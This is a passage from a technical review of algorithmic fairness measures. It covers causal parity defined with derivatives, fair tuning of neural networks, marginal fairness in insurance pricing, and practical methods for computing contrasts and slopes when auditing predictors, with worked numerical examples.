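The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. In the worked example, the unconstrained predictor −A + Z + W is counterfactually fair because the direct and indirect effects of A on it cancel. If a regulator forbids the direct path and permits the rest, the right predictor is Z + W, which is not counterfactually fair because it rises by 1 for each unit increase in A.

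Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, connect counterfactual fairness to statistical parity. In their model of student grades, a hidden ability is independent of gender, and an analyst can recover it from coursework and gender together. They prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when men and women of equal ability have the same distribution of predictions. This condition can be checked, but whoever decides how coursework translates into ability has a lot of influence over which predictors pass.

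This work also assumes that the protected attribute has a limited number of values. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption, and its method needs a separate calculation for each value.

### Parity in derivatives

Edström and colleagues define causal statistical and predictive parity with derivatives instead of contrasts. By the chain rule, a small change in A reaches the prediction along a path in proportion to the product of the slopes at each arrow. For a path A → W → Ŷ, where Ŷ is the prediction, the product is

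(∂W/∂a) · (∂Ŷ/∂w).

Statistical parity in derivatives (SPD) holds along a path if the product of the slopes along that path is zero at every value of the attribute and of the background variables. A direct path has only one slope, ∂Ŷ/∂a.

Predictive parity in derivatives (PPD) compares the predictor with the real world. If the designer models only the final prediction and leaves the other features as they are, it requires

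∂Ŷ/∂w = ∂E[Y given all its parents]/∂w

at every combination of the parents' values. In the worked example, the prediction must rise by 1 per unit of W and by 1 per unit of Z.

If the designer also replaces features along the path with artificial versions, PPD requires a match at every arrow, which is stricter than matching the path's overall effect. For example, a predictor that halves one slope and doubles the next matches the overall effect but violates PPD.

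A fair predictor, in this framework, satisfies SPD along every not-allowed path and PPD along every allowed one.

#### From derivatives back to contrasts

By Proposition 1 of the paper, SPD along every directed path from A makes all direct and indirect contrasts zero. The spurious effect can still be large. In the worked example, no directed path runs from A to the predictor Ŷ = Z, so Ŷ satisfies SPD trivially. But its average rises by 0.5 for each unit of A, because A and Z share a cause.

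Proposition 2 does the same for PPD. Suppose the designer models only the final prediction, as a deterministic function of the parents of Y. If all the background variables are independent, PPD along a path implies causal predictive parity for every contrast in A along that path. This holds because if the prediction and the expected outcome have the same slope in W everywhere, they differ by an amount that doesn't depend on W, and this amount cancels when we subtract the values at two points.

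PPD refers to an observed average, so it needs the independence assumption to rule out unmeasured confounding. Suppose a hidden variable C raises both W and Y, with W = C + noise and Y = W + C, where C and the noise have equal variance. People whose W is one unit higher have a Y that is 1.5 units higher on average, but raising someone's W by one unit raises their Y by only 1. A predictor with a slope of 1.5 therefore satisfies PPD but overstates the causal effect by half.

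The assumption is stricter than necessary, though. The worked example violates it because H links A and Z, but the slopes of the expected outcome are still the causal ones because H doesn't enter the equation for Y directly.

#### A zero product does not imply a missing arrow

Edström and colleagues remark that if SPD holds along a path, at least one arrow on that path is missing. This is true for a direct path, where a slope of zero everywhere means that the predictor ignores the attribute, but not for longer paths, because a product can be zero everywhere even if neither factor is.

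For example, let a customer's bank balance be W = U + 0.01 · a · max(U, 0)², where a is age and U is a background variable between −1 and 1. Age raises the balance of savers, who have U > 0, and has no effect on the balance of people in debt. A lender's risk score is min(W, 0)², which rises with the size of a debt and ignores savings. The slope of the score in W is zero for savers, and the slope of W in age is zero for people in debt, so the product of these slopes is zero for everybody, although age influences the balance and the balance influences the score.

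The lender's score does not depend on age in this case, so SPD gives the right result. But it would be wrong to conclude from that result that the lender ignores balances or that age doesn't affect them.

The published proof of Proposition 1 has a gap because it uses the missing arrow, but the proposition still holds if the equations are smooth. As the mediators move gradually from their values at a0 to their values at a1, the slope of the prediction is the sum of the products along the indirect paths. SPD makes each product zero, so the slope integrates to a contrast of zero. The value of A that the predictor receives doesn't matter, since SPD along the direct path means the predictor doesn't respond to it.

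### When a fair predictor exists

SPD and PPD can conflict. In the simplest case, where the direct path from A to Y is not allowed but the path from W to Y is, a predictor that satisfies both exists if and only if A and W do not interact in the expected outcome (Theorem 1 of the paper).

Let m(a, w, z) be the expected outcome given all its parents. The condition is that the mixed derivative ∂²m/∂w∂a is zero everywhere.

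Suppose first that a fair predictor f exists. SPD means that f doesn't depend on a, so neither does its slope in w. PPD means that this slope equals ∂m/∂w at every value of a, so ∂m/∂w doesn't depend on a, which is the condition.

Now suppose the condition holds. Then m is a sum g(w, z) + h(a, z), in which neither term contains both a and w. For any reference value c, the predictor f(w, z) = g(w, z) + h(c, z) satisfies SPD because it doesn't contain a. It also satisfies PPD because f, g and m all have the same slope in w.

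This predictor is m(c, w, z). If the condition holds, a designer who has a good unconstrained model only has to enter the same age for everyone. If Z is also an allowed path, A must not interact with Z either.

The same argument works for a binary attribute, with a difference in place of the derivative in a. A fair predictor exists only if the gap m(1, w, z) − m(0, w, z) does not vary with w. If men's re-arrest rate is 10 points higher than women's at every number of prior offences, a fair predictor exists. If the gap is 5 points for people without priors and 15 points for people with ten, then priors raise the rate more steeply for men, and no single slope fits both men and women.

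Edström and colleagues call the condition a strong assumption, and it is more restrictive for probabilities than it may appear. In the earlier re-arrest example, ageing from 40 to 60 lowered the probability by 0.332 for one person and by 0.150 for another, so age interacts with the rest of the record and no fair predictor exists. But the logit, the log-odds from which the model computes the probability, falls by 1.6 for both, so on that scale there is no interaction and a fair predictor exists. Edström and colleagues tune logits in their COMPAS experiment, so whether the two goals conflict there depends partly on the choice of scale.

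Intervening earlier on the path can sometimes avoid a conflict at the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on the product of W and Z, and the not-allowed path is A → W → Y. Making the predictor flat in W would distort its slope in Z. Edström and colleagues instead generate an artificial Ŵ from Z alone and feed that to the predictor. This works if A and Z do not interact in the equation for W, but two people with the same Z then get the same prediction, however much their real W differs.

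### Fair tuning and its simulation

When no fair predictor exists, a designer has to compromise. Edström and colleagues propose a procedure for neural networks called fair tuning. They first train an unconstrained network Ŷ_U to predict the outcome. They then copy it and adjust the copy, Ŷ, to minimise

prediction loss between Ŷ and Ŷ_U + λ_SPD · (size of the not-allowed slopes of Ŷ) + λ_PPD · (distance between the allowed slopes of Ŷ and those of Ŷ_U).

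The two weights λ set the priorities. The copy is always trained to match the unconstrained network rather than the data, which limits overfitting but lets the copy inherit any errors in that network's slopes.

The simulation uses two versions of the four-variable model. The condition of Theorem 1 holds in the linear version, Y = −A + Z + W + noise, but not in the multiplicative version, Y = A·Z·W + noise. Each of the 500 replicates has 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases. The noise variances are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. The weights range from 0.5 to 100 times the noise variance, so both are zero when there is no noise, and only five of the six noise levels test the tuning.

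Three methods are compared with the unconstrained network. The first is fair tuning with equal weights, and the second penalises only the slope in A. The third, which Edström and colleagues base on work by Lindholm and colleagues, replaces everyone's value of A with the average.

Heavier weights improved both SPD and PPD in the linear version, but only SPD in the multiplicative version. The clearest comparison came from a separate run at zero noise, with 1,024 settings of the weights chosen independently of the noise. Fair tuning came close to zero on both losses in the linear version but stayed far from that point in the multiplicative one. Since the theorem is already proved, these results are evidence that the tuning procedure works.

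#### Where the influence of A goes

In the linear version, penalising only the slope in A moved that slope from −1 to 0 as intended, but the network's slopes in W and Z also fell, from about 1 to about 0.5 each. The network had shifted the influence of A onto the features correlated with it. This is the proxy problem of fairness through unawareness, and it is why Edström and colleagues want PPD as well as SPD.

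The best estimate of A from the other two features is 0.6W + 0.2Z, so leaving A out of a least-squares regression turns −A + Z + W into exactly 0.4W + 0.8Z. The reported coefficient of 0.5 is close for W but clearly too low for Z.

The likely reason is that tuning stopped before it reached the optimum. It ran for only 20 passes through the data, and the prediction loss is fairly flat in this region. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 give a mean squared error 0.75 above the noise, compared with 0.6 at the exact solution. Edström and colleagues also observe that the slopes in W and Z fell by about as much in total as the slope in A rose. This isn't a general rule, since the exact decreases add up to 0.8, not 1.

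The exact values for three predictors show what each definition of fairness buys:

| | Unconstrained | A left out | Fair under SPD and PPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −A + Z + W | 0.8Z + 0.4W | Z + W |
| Direct slope in A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope in A through W | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total causal slope in A | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rise in average prediction per unit of A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Squared error above the noise | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |

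The predictor that is fair along paths is three times as strongly associated with A as the unconstrained one. In this model the forbidden direct effect was offsetting the permitted influence, so removing it exposes the permitted influence in full. An auditor who measured only group gaps would conclude that tuning for fairness had made the predictor less fair. The fair predictor is also the least accurate of the three, although accuracy here is measured against an outcome that contains the forbidden influence.

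#### Comparison with entering the average

The construction in the proof of Theorem 1 enters the average value of A for everyone. In the linear version, this construction did very well on both SPD and PPD without tuning. The case for fair tuning therefore depends on situations where no fair predictor exists.

In the multiplicative version, entering the average of A predicted poorly and had the worst PPD of the fairness methods. But that average is zero in this simulation, so the product A·Z·W becomes zero and the method predicts roughly zero for everyone. With an exact unconstrained model, this adds 54 to the mean squared error, while the best predictor that ignores A adds only 4.8. An attribute like age, whose average is far from zero, would be a fairer test.

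### Marginal fairness in insurance pricing

Huang and Pesenti (2025), in *Marginal Fairness*, also define fairness using a derivative, but without a causal diagram. They study insurance under EU rules that let companies use gender to model claim costs but not to set premiums. A company first fits a cost model g(A, X) to the protected attribute A and the other features X. It then computes each premium from X alone, by applying a risk measure to the costs of people with those features. The risk measure can be the average cost or can give more weight to large losses.

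To test whether a premium is marginally fair, we replace everyone's A with A(1 + δ), leave X and its statistical dependence on A unchanged, recompute the premium, and divide the change in the premium by δ. The premium is marginally fair if this ratio tends to zero as δ approaches zero, for practically every value of X.

The marginal derivative differs from SPD. It concerns the cost model behind the premium. The premium itself doesn't take A as an input, so its slope in A along the direct path is zero. If cost is b0 + b1X + b2A and the premium is the average cost among people with the same X, the marginal derivative is b2 times the average of A among those people. It can be nonzero even when A and X are independent.

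The derivative is also taken with respect to a proportional change in A rather than a unit change, so it depends on where zero is on the scale of A. Suppose an attribute is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 15, independently of X, and cost is 300 + 4A. The average premium is 500 and its marginal derivative is 200. If the company records the attribute as A − 50 instead, the average premium is still 500 but the derivative is zero.

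The correction depends on the scale too. Huang and Pesenti derive the marginally fair rule that changes the risk measure's weights as little as possible. For a linear cost model and an average-cost premium, it is

(b0 + b1x) · (1 − m²/s),

where m is the average of A and s the average of A² among people with X = x. In the example this lowers the premium from 500 to about 25, which would bankrupt the insurer. With the attribute recorded as its distance from 50, the same formula leaves the premium at 500.

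For bounded attributes such as age, Huang and Pesenti use a different perturbation. It converts each person's rank in the age distribution to a normal score, stretches the scores, and converts them back to ages. People above the median age become slightly older and people below it slightly younger, so the starting point of the scale no longer matters.

The measures so far leave X unchanged when A changes. Huang and Pesenti also define a cascade version, in which X moves with A according to their statistical dependence. This version captures indirect influence, but without causal assumptions it can't separate the effects of A on X from associations due to a shared cause.

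*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) keeps the company's pricing principle and changes the probabilities it is applied to. It combines insensitivity to several protected attributes with a constraint on the conditional expectation, which the earlier method lacks.

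## Computing both measures on a trained model

An auditor who can run a predictor on a dataset of people can compute the direct effect of a protected attribute on each person's prediction. This requires no causal diagram, because the auditor changes only the attribute, and no observed outcomes, because the calculation only compares predictions with each other.

### The contrast

1. Take a file of n people like those who will face the predictor.
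2. Make two copies. Set the attribute to a0 for everyone in one copy and to a1 for everyone in the other, and leave all other features alone.
3. Run the predictor on both copies and subtract the two predictions for each person.
4. Average the n differences to get the signed average contrast, or their absolute values to get the absolute one.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the n differences by √n to get the standard error of the signed average.

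In the re-arrest example, the probability is the logistic function of x − 0.08(age − 40). Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, half with x = 0 and half with x = 3. The contrast between ages 40 and 60 is −0.332 for the first group and −0.150 for the second, so the average is −0.241, the standard deviation is 0.091 and the standard error is 0.003. An auditor who treated the two columns of predictions as separate samples would get a standard error of 0.012, which is about four times too large. The same people appear in both columns, so most of the variation between people cancels when one column is subtracted from the other.

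This standard error covers only the uncertainty from which people happen to be in the file. Statistical software usually reports another one, which covers how much the model could vary with different training data. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (Feltham, 2026) gives the usual formula, called the delta method. The variance of the measure is roughly gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the model's coefficients and g is the gradient of the measure with respect to them. Machine learning models rarely come with a Σ, so Arel-Bundock's marginaleffects package gives no standard errors for them, as its chapter *Machine learning* explains.

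An auditor of one fixed predictor doesn't need Σ and can use step 5. To find out whether a training method reliably produces low dependence, one has to retrain the model many times, as Edström and colleagues did with 1,000 random resamples of the COMPAS data.

An average contrast over everybody mostly reflects the majority. Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) give an example in their paper on *fmeffects*, an R package for computing contrasts that changes a category only for records that don't already have it. They use a random forest that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. Changing the 21 holidays in the data to ordinary days raises predicted rentals by 196 on average, while changing the 710 ordinary days to holidays lowers them by 133. The five steps above would give a difference of about 135, close to the figure for ordinary days and well below the one for holidays. If a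 protected group is small, it makes sense to report its average separately, although the standard error will be larger. If we treat the days as independent, the standard error is about 48 rentals for the holidays and 6 for the ordinary days.

### The derivative

Automatic differentiation is the most accurate way to get a derivative. Libraries such as PyTorch, which Edström and colleagues use, record every arithmetic operation in a prediction and apply the chain rule backwards from the output to the inputs. In the re-arrest example, the logit falls by 0.08 per year of age, and the logistic function has slope p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of one half. Multiplying −0.08 by 0.25 gives the derivative of −0.02 per year for the 40-year-old with x = 0.

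One backward pass gives the slope in every feature, so an auditor doesn't need a separate pass for each protected attribute. If each person's prediction depends only on their own record, one pass can also cover the whole dataset, because differentiating the sum of all predictions gives each person's own derivative.

The alternative is a central difference,

[f(a + h/2, x) − f(a − h/2, x)] / h,

with a small step h. This needs two predictions per person and no access to the model's code. The manual page for slopes in marginaleffects, *Slopes (aka Partial derivatives, Marginal Effects, or Trends)*, sets the default step to 0.0001 times the range of the variable. For ages from 18 to 70 that is 0.0052 years, or about two days.

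If the step is too long, curvature makes the slope estimate inaccurate. For the 40-year-old with x = 3, the forward difference f(41, x) − f(40, x) is 3.7% steeper than the true slope. A central difference with the same one-year step is within 0.1%, because the errors on the two sides nearly cancel. The manual page gives the forward formula in one place and the central formula in another. Which one the software uses hardly matters at the default step, but it would matter if a user raised the step to several years.

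Rounding erases a step that is too short. Many neural networks store numbers in single precision, where the next number above 40 is about 0.000004 larger. With a step of a millionth of a year, both copies of the record still have an age of exactly 40, and the computed slope is zero. Rounding the output has the same effect at longer steps. The prediction for x = 0 changes by 0.0001 over two days of age, so a lender's website that shows probabilities to two decimal places would show no change. The auditor would need a step of several years, and the result would then be a contrast divided by its length.

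Preprocessing causes errors that are harder to notice. Designers often rescale age by its standard deviation before feeding it to a network, so the derivative with respect to that column is in probability per standard deviation, not per year. Sometimes age also enters through more than one column. Suppose a score is −0.06 · age + 0.0005 · age², and age squared is stored as a separate feature. The gradient for the age column is −0.06, but at age 40 the score falls by only 0.02 per year. Contrasts have the same problem if the auditor changes the age column but forgets to update other columns derived from it, such as age squared or an age band. The safest approach is to change the raw attribute and rerun the whole pipeline, including preprocessing.

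### What each method needs

| | Contrast | Central difference | Automatic differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | predictions only | predictions only, with many decimals | the model's code and parameters |
| Works on trees and yes-or-no decisions | yes | no, if the step is small | no |
| Work per person, for one attribute | two runs | two runs | one run and one backward pass |
| The analyst has to choose | two values | a small step | nothing |

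Automatic differentiation requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only query the model can still estimate a derivative if the predictor is smooth and its outputs have enough digits.

Training a model to have small slopes is more demanding than measuring them, because the training program must also differentiate the slopes with respect to the network's parameters. Edström and colleagues therefore advise designers to use a twice-differentiable activation function (the nonlinear step between a network's layers).

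Version 1.0.0 of the marginaleffects package, published on 3 September 2026, computes both measures, as slopes and contrasts, for more than 100 classes of models (RDocumentation, 2026). The *Machine learning* chapter names fairness audits as a use and demonstrates the package on boosted trees that predict the price of London Airbnb listings. Using contrasts, it finds that two extra bedrooms raise the predicted price by £23 on average.

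Feltham's Margins.jl, a Julia package, computes derivatives for continuous variables and contrasts for binary and categorical ones. Feltham argues for fast software because slow software has led researchers to compute the effect for a single person with average features instead of averaging the effect over everyone. On 500,000 records, Margins.jl computed average effects with standard errors, but the marginaleffects package ran out of memory.

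### Should auditors abandon derivatives?

Scholbeck and colleagues think the contrast is a better measure than the derivative, because readers mistake a slope for the change in the prediction over one unit and because trees and forests have slopes of zero almost everywhere.

The error from reading a slope as the actual change in the prediction depends on the unit. For the 40-year-old with x = 3, the slope is −0.0036 per year and the prediction falls by 0.0037 over the next year, so the slope understates the drop by 4%. If the auditor measures age in decades, the slope is −0.036 and the prediction falls by 0.052 over the next decade, so the slope understates the drop by 31%. Reporting slopes per year and contrasts for anything longer would answer most of this objection, at least for age.

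The objection about trees is much stronger, and Löwe and colleagues repeat it. A small step can also give an answer less accurate than zero. Suppose a tree's predicted risk drops by 0.1 at age 25 and is flat elsewhere, and ages are spread evenly from 18 to 70. With the default step of 0.0052 years, the computed slope is −19 per year for anyone within a day of their 25th birthday and zero for everyone else. Only about one person in 10,000 is that close, so in a dataset of 1,000 people the average derivative will be exactly zero about nine times out of ten. Otherwise it will usually be −0.019 per year, which is ten times the actual average rate, a drop of 0.1 over 52 years.

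If the file records age in whole years, even these rare hits disappear, because tree-building programs usually place a split halfway between two observed values, and a two-day step from a whole number is too short to reach it.

A one-year step fixes the problem. About 19 of the 1,000 people then cross the jump, each person's prediction changes by −0.1, and the average is close to the correct −0.0019. Whether to call this number a derivative or a short contrast is debatable. Every method here except automatic differentiation subtracts two predictions, so in practice the disagreement is about how long the step should be.

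The *fmeffects* package implements the methods in Scholbeck and colleagues' paper, whose journal version appeared in 2024. Löwe and colleagues list the choice of step as a limitation of switching to differences, because the step "fundamentally influences" the result.

### Choosing the step

Software offers several conventional steps. The marginaleffects manual page *comparisons* includes one standard deviation around the mean, the interquartile range, the full range, and any two values the analyst picks. Suppose ages in a file run from 18 to 70, with a mean of 35, a standard deviation of 12 and quartiles at 25 and 42. For someone with x = 0, the re-arrest predictor then gives:

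| Step | Ages compared | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 29 and 41 | −0.227 |
| Interquartile range | 25 and 42 | −0.308 |
| Full range | 18 and 70 | −0.770 |

All three are correct, but the largest is more than three times the smallest. A company could make its predictor look better just by picking a short step. The first three conventions also depend on the file, so two auditors who both report "one standard deviation" may be comparing different ages. For a protected attribute, it is better to fix the two values in advance and choose them for a reason, such as a legal age limit.

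A single average difference can also hide opposite effects in different parts of the data. In the bike example, warming every day by 5°C raises predicted rentals by 307 on average. Löwe and colleagues used a decision tree to split the days into two groups, and found an average rise of 728 on days up to about 16°C and an average fall of 196 on warmer days. They also computed the non-linearity measure, which is 1 for a straight line, for a 5°C rise in temperature combined with a 10-point fall in humidity. It averaged only 0.36, so a straight line between the endpoints would describe this forest's predictions badly.

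#### Records that describe nobody

A long step can create combinations of attributes that no real person could have. For example, setting everyone's age to 20 can produce a 20-year-old whose first arrest was at 35. The contrast includes the predictor's outputs for these impossible cases. Those outputs correctly describe the predictor's behavior, but they are weak evidence about how it treats real defendants.

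The contrast may also depend more on the type of model than on what the model learned. Beyond the ages in the training data, a tree's prediction stays constant, while a neural network's usually continues some trend. Two predictors that agree on all real people can therefore have very different contrasts.

The *fmeffects* package can exclude changed records that fall outside the "envelope", meaning that some feature is below its lowest or above its highest value in the training data. Raising temperature by 5°C put 48 of the 731 days outside the envelope, and changing humidity and wind speed as well put 117 outside. The check excludes almost nothing in a contrast between two fixed ages. If everyone in the file comes from the training data and only age changes, to a value that someone in the data has, every feature stays within its range, so the check does not exclude the 20-year-old first arrested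 at 35.

The check does have an effect if everyone's age increases by 20 years. If the oldest person is 70, the check drops everyone over 50 from the average. With a 10-year increase, the average would include people up to 60, so the two averages would differ partly because they cover different people.

A better check is to look for real people who resemble the changed record. For each person whose age is changed to 20, the auditor can search the file for someone within a year or two of 20 with a similar number of prior offences and a similar charge. The auditor can then compute the contrast with and without the people who have no such match to see how much it depends on extrapolation.

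### How many model runs a continuous attribute needs

Edström and colleagues write that the computation for contrasts "scales quadratically" with the number of attribute values. For direct contrasts, the number of results grows quadratically, but the number of model runs does not.

An attribute with m values has m(m − 1)/2 pairs of values, but each person needs only one prediction at each value. For the 53 whole-year ages from 18 to 70, the auditor computes 53 predictions per person and subtracts them in pairs to get all 1,378 contrasts. For 6,000 people, that makes 318,000 predictions and 8.3 million subtractions. An ordinary computer can do the subtractions in well under a second.

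The signed average contrast between two ages is the difference between the average predictions at those ages, so all 1,378 results can be computed from 53 averages. Plotting these averages against age gives a partial dependence plot, which is easier to read than a table of pairs. The mean squared contrast over all pairs can also be computed without comparing each pair, because for each person it equals twice the sample variance of their 53 predictions. Only the average absolute contrast for each pair requires going through the pairs, and that still takes no new model runs.

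For attributes with many categories, the marginaleffects manual (Debian's copy of *comparisons.Rd*) lists options to compare each category with a reference category, the previous category, or every other category. With six categories, these options give 5, 5 and 15 contrasts respectively, all computed from six predictions per person.

Indirect contrasts can take more computation. They require predictions of the form f(a, W(a′)), where the predictor receives age a but the mediators W have the values they would have at age a′. Computing every combination of a and a′ takes m² runs per person, or 2,809 for 53 ages, so the claim that computation grows quadratically is right here. However, the definitions that Edström and colleagues take from Plečko and Bareinboim average only over people whose actual age is a0, for whom W(a0) is already observed. These definitions require only f(a, W(a0)) and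 f(a, W(a)) at every age a, which takes 2m − 1 runs per person, or 105. Simulating W at the other ages will probably be harder than running the predictor.

Derivatives take less computation than contrasts during training, when the program has to recompute the measure at every step. A penalty on all contrasts would need 53 predictions per record, while a penalty on the slope needs roughly one extra backward pass. In a timing experiment by Edström and colleagues, the slope penalty made training slower, but the time still grew only in proportion to the number of people, features and neurons. A designer who prefers contrasts could draw one random pair of ages for each record at each step. That takes two predictions and gives the right penalty on average, but adds some noise.

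### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Most classifiers compute a logit, turn it into a probability, and then compare the probability with a cut-off. An auditor can measure dependence at any of these stages, and the answers differ. For the two 40-year-olds in the re-arrest example:

| Output | Contrast with age 60, x = 0 | Contrast with age 60, x = 3 | Derivative at 40, x = 0 | Derivative at 40, x = 3 |
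|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −1.6 | −1.6 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Probability | −0.332 | −0.150 | −0.0200 | −0.0036 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision, cut-off 0.9 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Age changes the logit by the same amount for both people, but it changes the probability more for the person with x = 0. Depending on the cut-off, age can change the decision only for the person with x = 0, only for the person with x = 3, or for neither.

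The first two rows differ because of the chain rule. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit, so it depends on the person's predicted probability p, as *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) points out for models of this kind. Since p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, a logit slope of −0.08 per year gives a probability slope no steeper than −0.02 per year, and one close to zero for people whose predictions are near 0 or 1.

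The choice of scale complicates comparisons between models. Suppose retraining the predictor doubles every logit. Every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same, and every derivative in logits doubles. In probabilities, the derivative at age 40 doubles from −0.020 to −0.040 for x = 0, but shrinks from −0.0036 to −0.0004 for x = 3. We therefore can't say whether the new model depends more on age than the old one without first choosing a scale.

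Edström and colleagues use logits in their COMPAS experiment because a cut-off has no useful derivative. That is a reason to avoid decisions, but probabilities are just as differentiable as logits. A better argument for logits is that a penalty on probability slopes would barely affect confident predictions, since the probability's slope is the logit's slope multiplied by p(1 − p), which is tiny for them. The choice makes no difference if the slope is zero everywhere, because a constant logit gives a constant probability. For any other result, readers need to know the scale. Software doesn't always make this obvious. For example, the default scale in marginaleffects depends on the type of model.

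For decisions, the contrast shows whether a person's predicted class changes when only their protected attributes change. *Improving Fairness with Ensemble Combination* (Bian, 2026) calls the share of people whose class changes "discriminative risk". Members of a disadvantaged group are moved to the privileged group, and members of the privileged group to a randomly chosen disadvantaged one. The calculation needs only the model's predictions. Bian warns that a value of zero doesn't prove a model fair, as the table illustrates. At a cut-off of 0.6, neither person's decision changes between ages 40 and 60, although one person's probability falls by a third of the 0-to-1 scale. If the cut-off later moves to 0.4, that person's decision will depend on age.

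A derivative can also describe decisions if the auditor averages them across people before differentiating. Suppose everyone is 40, x follows a standard normal distribution, and the cut-off is 0.5. The slope of each person's decision with respect to age is zero, except for anyone exactly at the cut-off. But if everyone ages by a year, the share of people flagged falls from 50% to 46.8%, because those just above the cut-off drop below it. The slope of the share is −0.032 per year, which is the logit slope of −0.08 times the density of people at the cut-off, 0.399. To estimate this from queries, the auditor needs to change age by enough that a fair number of people cross the cut-off.

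### Signs that a computation has gone wrong

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every derivative is exactly zero, but contrasts are not | Trees, a cut-off, or a step lost in rounding | Use a step of a year or more |
| Most slopes are zero and a few are enormous | A tiny step across a jump | Use a step of a year or more |
| Halving the step changes the slope noticeably | Curvature if the step is long, rounding if it is short | Try several steps and use a range where the slope is stable |
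| Automatic differentiation and a central difference disagree | Rescaled age, or age in several columns | Change the raw attribute and rerun the whole pipeline |
| The number of people behind the average changes with the step | The software is excluding records | Compare steps on the same people |
| The contrast changes a lot without people who have no real match | Extrapolation | Use closer values, or report only people with a match |
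| The signed average is near zero and the absolute average is not | Effects in opposite directions | Report subgroups separately |
| Two models swap places between logits and probabilities | One model is more confident than the other | Use the output that determines what happens to people |

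## Estimating both measures when only data are available

An auditor outside the company usually can't rerun the predictor and may have only a file of each person's features, protected attribute and score, as ProPublica had for COMPAS. An analyst studying the real outcome has the same problem even with full access to the model, because nobody can change a person's age and observe the outcome again. PPD requires this kind of analysis because its reference is the slope of the expected outcome. Both the auditor and the analyst have to compare different people instead of two runs on the same person, so their estimates have sampling error and depend on who is in the data.

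### The raw group gap

Suppose a lender approved 60% of 500 men and 50% of 500 women. The variance of an approval rate p among n people is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the 10-point gap is

√(0.6 · 0.4/500 + 0.5 · 0.5/500) = 0.031,

or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, and halving its width would take four times as many people.

The smaller group contributes most of the error. With 950 men and 50 women, the standard error is 7.2 points, and a 10-point gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. The error is much larger when comparing two particular ages. If 1,000 people are spread evenly over the 53 whole-year ages from 18 to 70, each age has about 19 people, and the gap between two ages has a standard error of about 16 points.

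### The adjusted contrast and overlap

The raw gap mixes the direct effect with everything else that differs between the groups. An adjusted contrast compares people who have the same other features. Let m(a, x) be the average score or outcome among people with attribute a and other features x. The adjusted contrast is the mean of m(a1, X) − m(a0, X) over the population. In the lender's case, suppose the file records an income band:

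| Income | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 people, 70% approved | 200 people, 65% approved | 5 points |
| Low | 200 people, 45% approved | 300 people, 40% approved | 5 points |
| All | 500 people, 60% approved | 500 people, 50% approved | 10 points |

The adjusted contrast is 5 points, so half of the raw gap comes from income. Its standard error is 3.1 points, so we can't rule out an adjusted contrast of zero from this file. The 5 points are the direct effect of sex only if men and women in the same income band are alike in everything else the lender looks at.

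Suppose the approval rates in each band stay the same, but 490 men and 10 women have high incomes, while 10 men and 490 women have low incomes. The adjusted contrast is still 5 points, but its standard error rises to 11 points because each comparison now depends on a group of ten, even though the total number of people is unchanged. If no woman had a high income, the high band would allow no comparison at all. A regression would still produce an estimate for that band, but it would depend on the form of the regression equation rather than on a comparison of similar people.

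Adjusted contrasts need overlap because people with features x contribute more to the variance when nearly all of them are men or nearly all are women. If π is the share of men among them, their contribution is roughly proportional to 1/[π(1 − π)], which is 4.2 for a 60–40 split and 51 for a 98–2 split. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) uses the same proportionality for the per-person values behind a standard adjusted estimator.

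One response to weak overlap is to adjust for a summary of the features instead of all of them. *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap* (2026) shows that the chi-squared divergence between the two groups, which measures how far apart they are on such a summary, is a proxy for the lowest variance possible for an estimator that adjusts for the summary. Since the divergence depends only on the features, an auditor can roughly estimate the achievable precision before looking at any scores.

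Overlap is hard to satisfy for age. Estimating a contrast between ages 20 and 60 requires data on 20-year-olds with records like those of 60-year-olds, but few 20-year-olds have 15 prior offences.

### A slope at one point

A derivative compares people of nearly the same age, so it needs less overlap than a contrast, but its estimate is noisier. Suppose we have data on n people and estimate the average outcome at age 40 from everyone within h years of 40. If the curve is twice differentiable, the bias from including the neighbours is proportional to h², and the noise is proportional to 1/√(nh). To estimate the slope instead, we divide a difference between neighbours by a distance of about h. This divides both errors by h, leaving a bias proportional to h and noise proportional to 1/(h√(nh)). Narrowing the window therefore increases the noise faster than it did for the average, while widening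 it increases the bias.

The best compromise in both cases is a window that shrinks like n^(−1/5). The error of the level is then proportional to n^(−2/5) and the error of the slope to n^(−1/5). Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that no method can achieve faster rates. If the function is p times differentiable in d features, the error of a derivative of order m shrinks at best like n^(−(p − m)/(2p + d)), where m = 0 means the level. This result is for the error over a whole region, and Stone's earlier *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* gave the same rate at a single point.

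The next table gives the values of these rates for a twice-differentiable function and 10,000 people. The values show how much harder one task is than another, but they are not actual errors because they leave out constants that depend on the problem.

| | One feature | Data needed to halve the error | Five features | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.01 | 4 times | 0.01 | 4 times |
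| Level at a point | 0.025 | 6 times | 0.13 | 23 times |
| Slope at a point | 0.16 | 32 times | 0.36 | 512 times |

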